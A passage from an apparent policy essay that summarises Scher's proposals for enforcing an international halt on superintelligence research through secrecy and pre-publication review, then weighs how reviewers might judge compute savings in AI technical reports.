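Scher considers how governments could enforce an international halt to the development of superintelligence, but does not decide which research the halt should cover. His options include reviewing controlled research before publication and keeping existing algorithms and data from spreading. He points to United States nuclear law, which classifies information about weapon design by default, a rule known as "born secret". He concedes that algorithmic secrets are small and hard to secure, and that governments could misuse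 such controls to suppress legitimate research. Secrecy at one company is weaker than the international controls he describes, because competitors in other countries can keep publishing.

From this point of view, the combined procedure has the wrong default. A reviewer who can't name a harmful use for an optimiser setting would have to keep it internal instead of publishing it. One compromise would be to check each detail for a specific danger and also review the whole technical report for the total compute it could save other developers. Reviewers would then have to decide how large a saving is too large, and none of the three frameworks supplies a threshold.
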